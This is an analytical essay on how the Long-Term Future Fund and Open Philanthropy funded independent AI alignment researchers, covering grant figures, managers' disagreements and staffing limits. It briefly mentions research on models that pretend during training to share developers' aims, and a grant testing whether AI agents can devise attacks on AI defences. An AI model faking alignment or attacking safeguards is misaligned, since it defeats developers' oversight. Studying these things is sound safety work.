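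Because the fund averaged its managers' scores, Gleave's doubts alone could not stop a grant that his colleagues liked enough.

### Why a second grant was harder to get

Gleave also answered the participant who was worried about renewals. Gleave wrote that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the grantee had made strong progress and the managers believed that working independently was still the best option for that person. The bar was higher for renewals because of the fund's hits-based giving.

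Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fund will pay for a first year if it sees a 20% chance that the applicant is an excellent researcher. An excellent researcher has a 60% chance of producing something impressive in that year, and anyone else has a 10% chance. If the grantee produces something impressive, the chance that they are excellent rises to 60%. If they don't, it falls to 10%, half the chance that justified the first grant. With these numbers, 80% of grantees would look less promising at the end of the year than at the start.

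The fund could refuse all of them without applying a stricter standard. But a first grant also has value as a test, whatever the result, and the managers learn less from a second, so the research itself has to justify more of its cost. That is a reason to set a higher standard for second grants.

Grantees who hoped to stay independent needed more than strong progress. Good results make a researcher easier to hire, so the grantees with the best first year would often have the most trouble convincing Gleave that no organization was a good fit for them. Those with weak results would not get a renewal. Miles and Collman had just shown that a second grant was possible, but other grantees could not tell from two examples how many years the fund would keep paying.

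It was also unclear who would fund projects after their early stages. Habryka said at the Long-Term Future Fund's session that he was pretty worried about this too, and that the managers had not found a great solution. He liked the idea of the fund becoming something like a venture investor, paying for the early stages and leaving established projects to other funders. He had been trying to get better at predicting which projects could attract that later funding. The fund could not easily provide it, since supporting three organizations at $500,000 a year would use almost the whole budget, and he doubted that the managers could evaluate such organizations properly. Gleave was more optimistic that the fund could grow into supporting them.

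This plan suited projects that would turn into organizations, but a researcher who wanted to keep working alone would never need enough money to interest a large funder. Gleave suggested something like the "demo days" at which start-ups pitch to investors, but he wasn't sure there were enough potential funders to make one worthwhile.

Gavin Taylor, a board member at the virtual research institute IGDORE, described another route in the Long-Term Future Fund's thread. Researchers affiliated with such an institute can apply to academic funding agencies and effectively work independently, while the institute administers the money. The institute could also formally employ them, which might help with healthcare or welfare benefits. But Taylor conceded that academic money might be hard to get without a doctorate or publications, and many of the fund's grantees had neither.

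### Habryka's doubts about the fund

One participant asked Habryka about a passage in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report, where he had written that he was reducing the time he spent on the fund because he had become less excited about the value it could add at the margin. He wrote that he had various reasons, which he hoped to explain later. The passage does not mention independent researchers, and in the same report he recommended $40,000 for Tushant Jha, who planned to visit several organizations while working on AI alignment and broader strategy. Jha had published little, and Habryka relied mostly on strong references and a few conversations.

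Habryka promised a full answer in December but never posted one in the thread. When someone asked again, he said in the Long-Term Future Fund's thread that he had written a long "rant" for internal readers but had given up editing it because the situation kept changing. By then he was more excited about the fund than he had been in a long time.

He did give one reason elsewhere in the session. A participant had noticed that none of the three 2020 reports contained an obviously dumb grant, and wondered whether the managers were avoiding bets that would look odd to donors. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants. He thought this had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and said it was one reason he had become less engaged. He called the departure of Alex Zhu, who had recommended the three most independent alignment researchers of April 2019, a great loss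 in this respect. Habryka was therefore losing enthusiasm partly because he thought the fund was taking too few risks, and grants to unproven individuals were among its riskiest.

The participant added that some of the April 2019 grants had turned out better than they first looked. They recalled that, if asked at the time to pick out the most suspicious grants, they would have misjudged quite a few that they now considered good. This is one person's memory, and Vollmer thought some grants from that round had been bad, but it suggests that donors could not easily tell the good odd grants from the bad ones.

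Gleave, by contrast, looked at the same record and considered the fund fairly close to risk-neutral. He said about twice as many people complained that it took too much risk as complained that it took too little. He assumed that most projects would do little for the long-term future, so he rated an application low unless someone made a clear case for it. His higher bar for independent researchers came partly from this general caution.

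### The 2021 argument over scepticism

The disagreement came up again in 2021, when EA Funds announced that people could apply to the LTFF at any time. Vollmer, who wrote the announcement, said that great grants were hard to find. A forum user called xccf replied that the managers might only be failing to find grants they liked. According to xccf, the managers had said several times that they were "skeptical" of funding independent researchers, but an outside analyst had found that, among the fund's grantees, independent researchers did better than organizations.

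xccf acknowledged that the analyst's sample was small. A higher bar for independent researchers would also produce roughly this result, since those who passed it would be a more select group than the organizations. To show that the bar was too high, the analyst would have needed to know how well the people just below it would have done.

One of Gleave's fellow managers (then Bergal, Habryka, Evan Hubinger and guest manager Luisa Rodriguez) rejected the word "skeptical", saying it was definitely not an accurate summary of the manager's own position and probably not of the others'. Hardly any other funder had supported as many independent researchers. The post xccf had linked to said only that Gleave tended to apply a fairly high bar to long-term independent research, and the manager accepted that this implied some hesitation.

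The manager then admitted some hesitation too. The manager expected many great things to come out of independent research, but called it "a pretty big trap" for certain people. They could waste their abilities and have a bad time, so the fund needed to think carefully before making a marginal grant. Vollmer also denied the charge in the EA Funds thread. He believed that the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had gone to an independent researcher. He took the managers to be saying that independent research was psychologically and intellectually hard, and that they didn't want to pay for it when someone might do much better in an organization.

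These replies are consistent with what the managers had said in December. Fund managers can support many independent researchers, give one of them their highest score, and still believe that most people would do better with colleagues and a supervisor. The number of grants shows that the managers were willing to fund independent researchers, but they might have preferred that these researchers take jobs if there had been more of them.

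To xccf, Vollmer's explanation sounded paternalistic, because applicants knew far more than a busy grantmaker about their own psychology, their research and the organizations that might suit them. The objection is fair when a manager overrules someone with good reasons for working alone. It is weaker for newcomers, who may never have tried research without guidance and can't easily know how they will cope.

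xccf then turned to graduate school, which could also waste people's abilities and make them unhappy, but lasted five to ten times as long as an independent grant. On that reasoning, the fund should have been five to ten times as hesitant about paying for it. Yet it funded graduate students, and an earlier notice from EA Funds had said that the LTFF would be very excited to fund more academic scholarships.

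Gleave's colleague was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, but did not accept that the risk of a doctorate rises in proportion to its length, because many students leave one that doesn't suit them. The colleague had not counted, but thought the LTFF paid for far fewer people to attend graduate school than to do independent research. The colleague also saw no great default path for anyone who wanted to work on the long-term future.

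This disagreement with Gleave was sharper than any in the argument over the word "skeptical". In December, Gleave had said that a doctorate under a good supervisor was probably the best way to absorb most new people. A manager who thinks doctorates are riskier than independent research will see fewer good alternatives to a grant and so will approve more grants, even if they agree with Gleave that working alone is hard.

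xccf's last suggestion was to tell independent researchers that they could quit at any time and return the rest of the money. The manager thought the fund had already done this a few times, but would have had to look through the records to be sure.

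## The growth of individual grants in 2021 and 2022

While its managers were arguing about independent research, the Long-Term Future Fund was growing quickly. Bergal reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 between March 2022 and March 2023. Both figures include grants to organizations and students. For the time in between, *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) lists 27 grants, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists 18, and the fund's December 2021 report counts 34.

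| Period | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Three 2021 reports | 79 | $4.7 million | $60,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 | $9.1 million | $35,000 |

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million for the sixteen months from January 2022, or about $37,000 each. That was 7.7 times as many grants as in 2020 and seven times as much money. The mean grant fell slightly, so the fund grew by supporting more people and projects.

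The higher mean in 2021 comes largely from six grants of at least $200,000, which made up almost a third of the money. They went to two university students, a new laboratory at Cambridge, a forecasting tournament, a summer fellowship and a software project. The other 73 grants averaged about $45,000.

### Why the fund made more grants

Bergal's biggest change was to accept applications at any time, an idea she credited to Ozzie Gooen. She believed this brought in good projects that other funders would have missed. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the later period, and the share the fund approved rose from about 16% to 30%.

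The Long-Term Future Fund had enough money to meet this demand. In the spring of 2021 it expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, after $1.4 million in 2020. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote in the fund's May report that he didn't think AI safety was very short of funding, and that he expected the managers could probably raise the money if they found good opportunities. In 2022, a newer manager wrote in the fund's December report that a lack of great applications limited the fund far more than a lack of money did.

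If four times as many people apply, funders with enough money can make many more grants to individuals without changing their standards or thinking any better of independent research.

Hubinger had joined as a guest manager, a temporary role under close supervision, in the same round as Gooen and Daniel Eth. The three doubled the number of people evaluating applications that spring, since Bergal, Gleave and Habryka were the only regular managers. Luisa Rodriguez joined as a guest manager in June.

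Hubinger was especially open to newcomers. When he approved $27,645 for Andrei Alexandru's master's degree in machine learning, he wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he favoured most applications from people who shared the fund's aims and wanted to learn the subject. He thought AI safety badly needed more researchers. An upskilling grant like this one counts as a grant to an individual, but it doesn't show whether funders thought the recipient should later work alone.

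Grantees could now also decline a public write-up. In the sixteen months from January 2022, 52 did so, according to Bergal and colleagues, and their grants averaged about $27,000. Many of these grantees were probably individuals, but outsiders can't check. Only two grantees opted out of the December 2021 report. The published grants add up to about $306,000 less than the report's total, so those two probably received about 15% of the money.

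### Wentworth and Flint

In these reports, the managers praised John Wentworth, who had published many articles on the Alignment Forum, more enthusiastically than any other independent researcher. The fund gave him $35,000 in the May 2021 round to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the concepts people use, such as "tree", reflect patterns that a trained AI model would probably also find. If that is true of human values too, a model might be aligned without much special effort.

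Four of the six managers gave the grant the maximum score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. If the fund still used its 2020 scale and threshold, even a −5 from the manager who scored it lower would have left an average of 3, enough to approve the grant. Later that year, Vollmer said the fund's highest-rated grant had gone to an independent researcher, and he may have meant Wentworth.

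Hubinger, who wrote up the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's report, thought that studying the hypothesis could reveal a lot about how AI models work internally, though he didn't expect the results to change his mind much about whether alignment would come by default. He would have supported Wentworth even if the project hadn't excited him, because he wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure" and feel comfortable pursuing ideas that others found unpromising. He also noted that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two other MIRI researchers, were very positive about Wentworth's work.

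Wentworth's $35,000 grant gave him far less security than tenure, since he needed another grant before the end of the year. He then received $50,000 for six months of general research, on looser terms that didn't tie him to a particular project. Hubinger wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's December report that Wentworth was experienced enough for open-ended work. The fund's managers referred this grant to a private funder because they believed at the time that such general work might fall outside what a charity could pay for.

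In 2020, Gleave said that a renewal required both strong progress and a belief that working independently was still the best option for the person. Hubinger didn't discuss in either of his write-ups whether Wentworth would do better in an organization. He treated the quality of Wentworth's past work as enough reason to fund him.

Habryka made a similar case for Alex Flint, who had done about a year of independent research before receiving the $80,000 grant listed in the July 2021 report. Flint studied the unstated assumptions behind the ways researchers describe intelligent systems, so that researchers could decide whether to keep those assumptions. Habryka considered Flint's work among the best that independent researchers had produced. Many alignment problems had no clear formulation, and Habryka worried that researchers would replace the hard ones with easier ones that earned them prestige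 sooner. He thought Flint helped prevent this by stating the original problems more clearly.

Habryka recorded one reservation in the report by Bergal and colleagues, which was that Flint's reformulations sometimes lost something important. He found even this useful because it helped show where the important part was. He did not mention a mentor, an employer or what Flint might do after the grant.

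Although the mean stayed stable, the fund was now willing to pay much more for experienced people. Gietelink Oldenziel's August 2019 grant came to about $20,000 a year, while Wentworth's second grant came to $100,000 a year. An anonymous researcher with a strong record in alignment received $90,000 for six months of independent work, or $180,000 a year. Bergal explained that grant in a single sentence. Experience and local costs account for part of the difference, but the fund no longer paid only for inexpensive trials.

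### Grants the managers had doubts about

In the Long-Term Future Fund's May report, Gleave still applied a fairly high bar to long-term independent research, but he recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year moving from theoretical computer science into alignment. Shimi had a doctorate, and Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi wanted a job at an organization but was having trouble finding one during the pandemic, so the grant was in effect bridge funding. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier research had only six citations.

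Joe Collman's case was harder because this was his third grant, and after several years of funding Gleave would normally have expected a clear record of successful projects. Collman was working on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue with one another and a human judges the result. He had found a new problem with the method and suggested a variation that Gleave thought promising, but Gleave had no detailed write-up to assess. Gleave approved $35,000 anyway, because risky research may not produce quick results. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he warned that concrete output would count for more next time.

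Tegan McCaslin also received a third grant, of $80,401, for research on AI forecasting and strategy. In 2019, Habryka had supported her mainly so that she could find a new place to work. Two years later she was still independent, and Eth was somewhat sceptical that this was best for her. He liked her ambitious comparisons of biological evolution with machine learning, although they relied on very few data points. He thought academics would probably dismiss such work as too speculative.

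Eth also wrote that he had general worries about long-term independent research, because researchers can lose touch with what their field needs, get too little feedback to improve, and produce good work that hardly anyone reads. He saw no sign that McCaslin had the first problem, but he thought her research got less attention than it deserved. He advised her to publish more unfinished work on forums. Eth was trying to make independent research work better, rather than turning to an organization as Gleave usually did.

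Some of the smaller grants in the December report were gambles. A researcher using the pseudonym Gurkenglas received $14,125 to spend three months building a tool to show what the parts of a neural network do. Gleave called the direction somewhat speculative but thought it was worth funding, and worth renewing if the results showed promise.

Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that he knew little about Eziz. He supported the grant because he considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in the field and wanted more people to work with him. Eziz would have a mentor but would not work within an institution. Habryka had proposed something similar in 2020, when he said that if he had a fortune, he would use it to help the best researchers build support around themselves.

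### Independent alignment research as a share of the money

Eight grants in the three 2021 reports clearly paid for alignment research outside a university or an organization. Wentworth and Shimi received two each, and Flint, Collman, Gurkenglas and the anonymous researcher received one each. Together they come to $381,480, about 8% of the total. Adding the grants to Eziz and four others who planned to work closely with a more established researcher or organization raises the share to about 10%.

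The strict share in April 2019 was also about 10%. The fund later had much more money, but the published reports show that it gave independent alignment researchers about the same proportion. Anonymous and unreported grants make this comparison rough.

Two of Gleave's grants to universities were together worth more than all eight. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate, and David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge received up to $200,000, although the fund hoped to recover up to $120,000 of that from another funder. Gleave was often reluctant to pay for doctorates because the strongest candidates could usually get money elsewhere, but Elders, who had five offers, was ineligible for most other funding.

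Gleave wanted many more academic laboratories that specialized in safety. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report that the shortage of mentors might soon end, since more senior researchers were graduating and looking for faculty posts. In 2020, he had expected grants to individuals to become a smaller part of the fund's work once organizations could take in more people. He was helping to bring about that shift by funding Krueger's laboratory.

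### Bergal's account of her time as chair

Bergal published *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* in August 2023, as she was preparing to step down. EA Funds described her departure as part of its separation from Open Philanthropy. She named small grants to individuals as one of the fund's main contributions, because it had been among the first funders to make them. She thought the fund's overall impact had been good.

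The grantees Bergal called "great" were more varied: Manifold Markets, a prediction market company; AXRP, a podcast about AI risk; the video-maker Robert Miles; a forecasting tournament on existential risk; Krueger; Vanessa Kosoy; and SERI MATS, which trains alignment researchers under mentors. Only Kosoy fits the usual picture of an independent alignment researcher, so Bergal's praise for small grants to individuals covers much more than solitary research. Her list omits Wentworth and Flint, but she was giving examples, not ranking grantees.

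Most of her criticism concerned the fund's service to applicants. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few people waited a very long time. She blamed the fund's part-time structure, rolling applications that needed steady attention, and the extra work after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She also accepted a fair share of the blame herself.

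The managers had also begun talking to one another less. Bergal wrote that the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She had no particular reason to think the grants had become worse. But Wentworth's high score in 2021 reflected the opinions of five people, while by 2023 an approval often reflected those of only two. Gleave and Hubinger had left by then, so we can also learn less from the later grants about the managers who had argued over independent research.

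### The criticism of personal networks

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, criticized its reliance on personal networks in a comment of 3 August 2023 on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She agreed with much of the retrospective but thought the problem went beyond slow replies. She wrote that managers had a lot of power and little support, and that the fund found it easy to support people from effective altruism and the closely related rationalist community but was much less likely to notice promising outsiders.

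Kagan had left the fund because her work on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity legally responsible for EA Funds, took too much of her time. She didn't return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. She also had broader disagreements with the charity's leadership about strategy, which Effective Ventures gave as the reason for her resignation from its US board. But she had taken part in the process she described, and the fund's own reports support much of her account.

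Wentworth's references, for example, came from Hubinger's colleagues at MIRI. Hubinger stayed out of the vote on Shimi's first grant because the two worked together, but he evaluated a further $17,355 for Shimi in December 2021, and that write-up doesn't mention a recusal. Relying on a network can be reasonable when, as in Wentworth's case, the work is public and anyone can check whether it deserves the praise.

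The managers sometimes funded people they barely knew, such as Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who applied to study how altruism evolved. Hubinger liked the idea, talked to him, and knew the person Carauleanu would work with. The grant was for $2,491, about a fourteenth of Wentworth's first grant.

Kagan suggested hiring managers with more time and less expertise. Joel Becker, another commenter, asked whether the fund could hire more easily if it put less weight on expertise. Bergal told him that, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject excellent projects or missed serious problems. She couldn't easily tell when this had happened, so she ended up reading the full applications herself. She was confident that lowering the standard for managers would lead to worse grants, but less sure whether faster decisions might make up for that.

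Kagan said that a lack of time pushed the Long-Term Future Fund towards individuals, and Gooen's figures in the fund's May 2021 report help explain why. Gooen estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate, but that a $4 million project could easily take more than 60, even if the organization wanted only $20,000 from the fund. The fund would then give away $2,000 per hour of evaluation in the first case and less than $350 in the second.

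Paying for the whole $4 million project would have made the 60 hours worthwhile but used almost half of what the fund gave away in the year to March 2023. Bergal avoided part of the problem when the research organization Rethink Priorities applied for money for its new team working on the long-term future. She assessed the team much as she would have assessed several independent researchers, and the fund paid a quarter of the budget.

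In twelve weeks, a manager who worked five hours a week on the fund could evaluate either one project of the size Gooen described or six individuals. Even managers who believed organizations did better research would therefore have had a practical reason to approve many grants to individuals.

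## Open Philanthropy's larger grants to organizations

Unlike the LTFF, Open Philanthropy had full-time staff and far more money, and its grants for alignment research went mostly to universities and research organizations. This doesn't show that it thought less of independent researchers than the LTFF did, because a large funder can have other reasons for making few small grants. Open Philanthropy did not state a preference for organizations in its application pages, calls for proposals or staff's public answers. The preference is an inference from its grants and from descriptions by people at other funders.

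### What Open Philanthropy told individuals

In 2023, Open Philanthropy told potential applicants that it found most of its grants through its own searches and contacts, and that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals. This policy applied to organizations too, but it probably excluded independent researchers more often, because a grantmaker searching for projects will come across a well-known university laboratory sooner than a researcher with no employer.

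The same page listed several programmes that did take applications from individuals. One paid salaries to people who supported student groups, and another gave scholarships to undergraduates. A third, career development and transition funding, supported education or projects that would put someone in a better position to improve the long-term future. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still listed this programme. It was open to people at any career stage, and the activities it covered included graduate study and professional training.

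These programmes resembled the LTFF's upskilling grants and bridge funding. A physicist who wanted six months to move into alignment was an obvious candidate, but someone like Wentworth, who was already doing the research and wanted to continue, fitted less well.

An established researcher could answer a call for research proposals instead. In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Anyone could apply, and Open Philanthropy specifically mentioned people working independently. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over up to two years. Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals was also open to people working independently.

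### The grants it made

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) announced $14,459,002 in awards from the 2021 call. It names 24 recipients, 19 of them at universities or similar academic institutes and one at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The recipients include Roger Grosse at Toronto, Samuel Bowman at New York University and Chelsea Finn at Stanford. The awards average about $600,000 per named recipient, though the list may be incomplete.

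The announcement lists the other four, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor, without an institution. Open Philanthropy named institutions only where applicable, so these four probably had no host for the work. They make up one in six recipients, a higher share than one would expect from a funder with a rule against independents. Their share of the money is unclear because the announcement doesn't break it down by recipient.

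David Bau, one of the academics, later received more. Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for his research on interpreting large language models, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots. Many grants counted as grants to organizations similarly support the research of one named professor, and they show a funder's confidence in that person as well as in the institution.

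Some grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended $19,231 to Adam Jermyn for independent technical research on alignment. This was the kind of grant the LTFF made, and about half the LTFF's average.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Projects from the 2021 call | $14,459,002 | Alignment research with deep learning |
| Northeastern University | $562,128 | David Bau's research on interpreting language models |
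| ETH Zürich | $130,000 | A test of whether AI agents can devise attacks on AI defences |
| Adam Jermyn | $19,231 | Independent alignment research |
| Catherine Brewer | about $11,622 | An AI safety group in Oxford |

Open Philanthropy also recommended a modest university grant of $130,000 to ETH Zürich. These examples are consistent with Habryka's 2020 statement that Open Philanthropy "very rarely" went below about $300,000. They do show that it had no fixed minimum, and Jermyn's grant shows that it did not completely refuse to fund people working alone.

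Another estimate comes from the question session on *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), where one of the fund's grantmakers guessed that Open Philanthropy's teams for long-term risks made roughly as many grants as the LTFF, but that each was 10 to 20 times as large. The LTFF's grants averaged about $40,000 in 2022, so by this guess Open Philanthropy's would have averaged $400,000 to $800,000.

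### Why a funder short of staff prefers large grants

Suppose a grantmaker has $3 million to spend and can either support one organization or give $30,000 each to a hundred people. With Gooen's rough figures of 10 hours to evaluate a small project and 60 for a large one, the choice looks like this:

| | One organization | 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | $3 million | $3 million |
| Hours per grant | 60 | 10 |
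| Total hours | 60 | 1,000 |
| Money granted per hour | $50,000 | $3,000 |

A grantmaker with 1,000 hours a year for investigations could use all that time to fund the hundred individuals, or use it to investigate 16 organizations and give away $48 million.

A funder with plenty of money but too little staff time should compare what its grants achieve per hour of work. With these figures, a dollar given to individuals would have to do about 17 times as much good as a dollar given to the organization for the hundred small grants to be the better use of the year. A grantmaker could therefore believe that independent researchers were ten times as cost-effective and still choose the organization. A funder with plenty of staff but too little money should compare results per dollar instead.

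The factor of 17 depends heavily on how many hours each grant is assumed to have taken. Open Philanthropy said it investigated larger grants in more depth, and if the $3 million grant took 300 hours, the factor would fall to about 3. The estimate for small grants seems reasonable. According to one grantmaker in Zhang's thread, the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that is about 11 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. But the LTFF was slow and overstretched, so doing the job properly would have taken longer.

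### How short of staff it was

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team, described the shortage in a recruitment post, *New roles on my team* (2023). Cotra wrote that Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first and that Catherine Olsson had joined by around 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead was managing both of them and half of Bergal's time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left for other roles in 2021. For a while, Karnofsky handled the bigger grants, such as those to the nonprofit Redwood Research, while Bergal handled smaller ones, including those from the call Beckstead had started.

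Cotra began making grants in late 2022 and soon spent all her time on emergency grants to projects that had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, considerably more per year than in the previous several years. Yet it had fewer people working on these grants than between 2015 and 2021. At $30,000 each, $25 million would have funded more than 800 grants, or about eight years' work for the grantmaker in the example above.

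Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy and still chaired the LTFF, said she would not infer that a project was a poor use of money just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. She was speaking for herself, in reply to a participant in Zhang's thread who had asked why Open Philanthropy didn't pay for the excellent projects that the LTFF could no longer afford. She explained that Cotra was the only person working full-time on technical safety grants and that there was no open application for such work, though Open Philanthropy still funded some individuals and groups it found in other ways.

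She also estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. If so, Open Philanthropy had never judged most of the independent researchers the LTFF rated highly. One of her LTFF colleagues guessed that if they had all applied, Open Philanthropy would have taken months to reply or told most of them to apply to the LTFF instead.

Cotra had a reason to stress the shortage, because she was trying to hire. The LTFF's grantmakers had no such reason, but one of them said the number of people working on alignment grants, only one or two, was "shockingly low."

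The shortage also came partly from Open Philanthropy's own standards. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question session about the same hiring round, staff said that few people with technical skills wanted to make grants when they could do research. Two of them recalled hiring rounds in which Open Philanthropy would have left posts empty if the top few candidates had been unavailable. One thought the hiring bar had probably been somewhat too high. A funder that would rather leave a post empty than lower its standard will make fewer small grants, even to people it thinks well of.

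### Was there also a preference for organizations?

Open Philanthropy had more people working on technical grants in 2020 than in 2023 and gave away less money, so the staff shortage of 2023 can't fully explain what Habryka observed in 2020. But grants also required other steps, such as approval from Tuna and Karnofsky, that took time whether the sum was $30,000 or $3 million. The LTFF, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, could also make the smaller grants. A participant in Zhang's thread quoted Open Philanthropy as writing that the LTFF had "supported projects we often thought seemed valuable but didn't encounter ourselves". This suggests that Open Philanthropy did not have a low opinion of grants to individuals.

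Staff had positive reasons for supporting universities. One of them said in Open Philanthropy's question session that universities usually cover a professor's own salary, but the professor has to raise money for each new student. Government research grants also often exclude computing, engineering help and data labelling. A grant to a laboratory could therefore add several researchers without paying their supervisor, while a grant to an independent researcher had to cover that person's living costs and usually funded only one person's work.

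An Open Philanthropy staff member, asked whether AI safety had enough junior people, said the field could use strong researchers at every level but was most short of people who could mentor newcomers. Gleave had made the same point at the LTFF in 2020 when arguing against long-term solitary work. Open Philanthropy's staff did not publicly draw the same conclusion, but a funder that thinks mentors are scarcest has good reason to fund the laboratories and programmes where they teach. Open Philanthropy's grants to the MATS training programme are consistent with this.

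Open Philanthropy's staff also had to defend research outside the AI companies, which some people would call independent even when it happens in a large university. One questioner asked whether such research still mattered when the companies had better models and equipment. The staff replied that outside researchers could influence the companies' methods, inform policy, and later join the companies, and that they could do useful interpretability research on small models. Nearly all of this would apply to a person working at home, although the staff mentioned academics and nonprofits, not solitary researchers.

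Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical grantmaking team before the 2025 call, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had limited funding. But he also wrote that when Open Philanthropy looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start. The LTFF's managers believed they knew of some, so the two funders were either looking at different people or applying different standards. Bergal's estimate of 10% makes it plausible that they were looking at different people.

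Open Philanthropy probably made few small grants mainly because of limited staff time and the fixed costs of each grant. Many people described these constraints, which would have had this effect whatever the staff thought of independent work. The staff's belief in the value of mentors and laboratories probably reduced the number of small grants further. There is little evidence that they had a low opinion of independent researchers as such.

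In Zhang's thread, one LTFF grantmaker guessed that another Open Philanthropy team, the one responsible for building the long-term-risk community, made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That guess may be much too high, since a colleague thought only five or six people on that team could make grants, and put total grants across all the long-term-risk teams at a level similar to the LTFF's. Even a considerably lower number would show that the same organization, with largely the same donor, made many more grants when it had the staff.

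### The 2025 call for technical proposals

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gave technical researchers an open application again. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It would fund anything from credits for commercial AI models to the start of a new research organization.

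Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. The planned $40 million could have paid for eight of the largest or 800 of the smallest. Most LTFF grants to individuals, including Wentworth's $35,000 in 2021, would have fallen below the usual minimum, but a full year's salary for an experienced researcher would have met it.

Applicants first wrote 300 words about their idea, and Open Philanthropy hoped to reply within two weeks. For a small grant, some more written information and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision, while larger grants needed more discussion. In the earlier example, small grants were unattractive because of the hours each one took, and this process reduced those hours. Open Philanthropy (2025) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the call for applications was partly an experiment to measure demand, so they should apply even if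 they weren't sure their project fitted.

People new to safety research could apply, as could graduate students, who might need more computing power for an ambitious experiment. One type of grant paid for a single project lasting six months to two years, including salaries for the applicant and any collaborators, so an independent researcher with a specific project could use it. New research organizations faced a higher bar and more checks than other applicants, which suggests that Open Philanthropy did not simply prefer organizations to individuals.

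Open Philanthropy directed individuals who wanted a career in these subjects to its career development and transition funding. This separated people with a research project from people who wanted help entering the field. The division was sensible, but neither programme was designed to provide the open-ended support that Hubinger had wanted for proven independent researchers.

The choice of topics probably mattered more to independent researchers than the eligibility rules. The call listed 21 research areas, and projects had to study large language models or produce insights that might transfer to them. Open Philanthropy especially wanted experiments, such as tests of whether a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. It warned that it would set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence,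 meaning AI far more capable than people.

Much of the independent work that the LTFF's managers had praised was conceptual or mathematical. Flint's attempts to expose hidden assumptions in alignment problems, for example, would have fitted best in an area with a high bar. A university theorist would have faced the same bar, but people doing this kind of research had been unusually likely to rely on grants like the LTFF's. Open Philanthropy said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking by importance.

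Jake Mendel, a former researcher who joined the team around the end of 2024, gave the best account of what happened next. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), he reported that the team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make more than $140 million in 2025. He did not say how much of this came from the call or how much went to individuals. A colleague credited him with funding dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, but did not say how many of the researchers had employers.

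The team had tripled over the year but still had only three people investigating grants. Each was responsible for about $47 million of the $140 million total. The pressure to make large grants was therefore at least as strong as it had been for Cotra, who had handled roughly $25 million in the first ten months of 2023.

Mendel's favourite example began around late 2024, when Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for an experiment's computing. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious in software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs behave as intended. They founded a start-up called Theorem, and later told Mendel that they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

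Mendel told this story to show that grantmakers do more than sort applications, and it supports his point. It also shows that a funder with a lot of money and few staff is likely to encourage a promising individual to start something bigger. The LTFF would probably have considered only the $10,000. Mendel's involvement led to an organization that cost a hundred times as much, which may well have been better for Gross and for the field. But this kind of encouragement would have been less useful to a researcher who only wanted to run the next experiment and write it up.

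Later programmes continued in this direction. In 2026, Coefficient Giving was inviting applications to Project Tailwind, which supports founders of new organizations that address catastrophic risks from AI.

### The argument over reliance on one funder

Gooen's worry about having only one large funder came up again in 2023. A participant in Zhang's thread agreed that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy, but the LTFF's slow replies made them wonder whether donors should look elsewhere for one.

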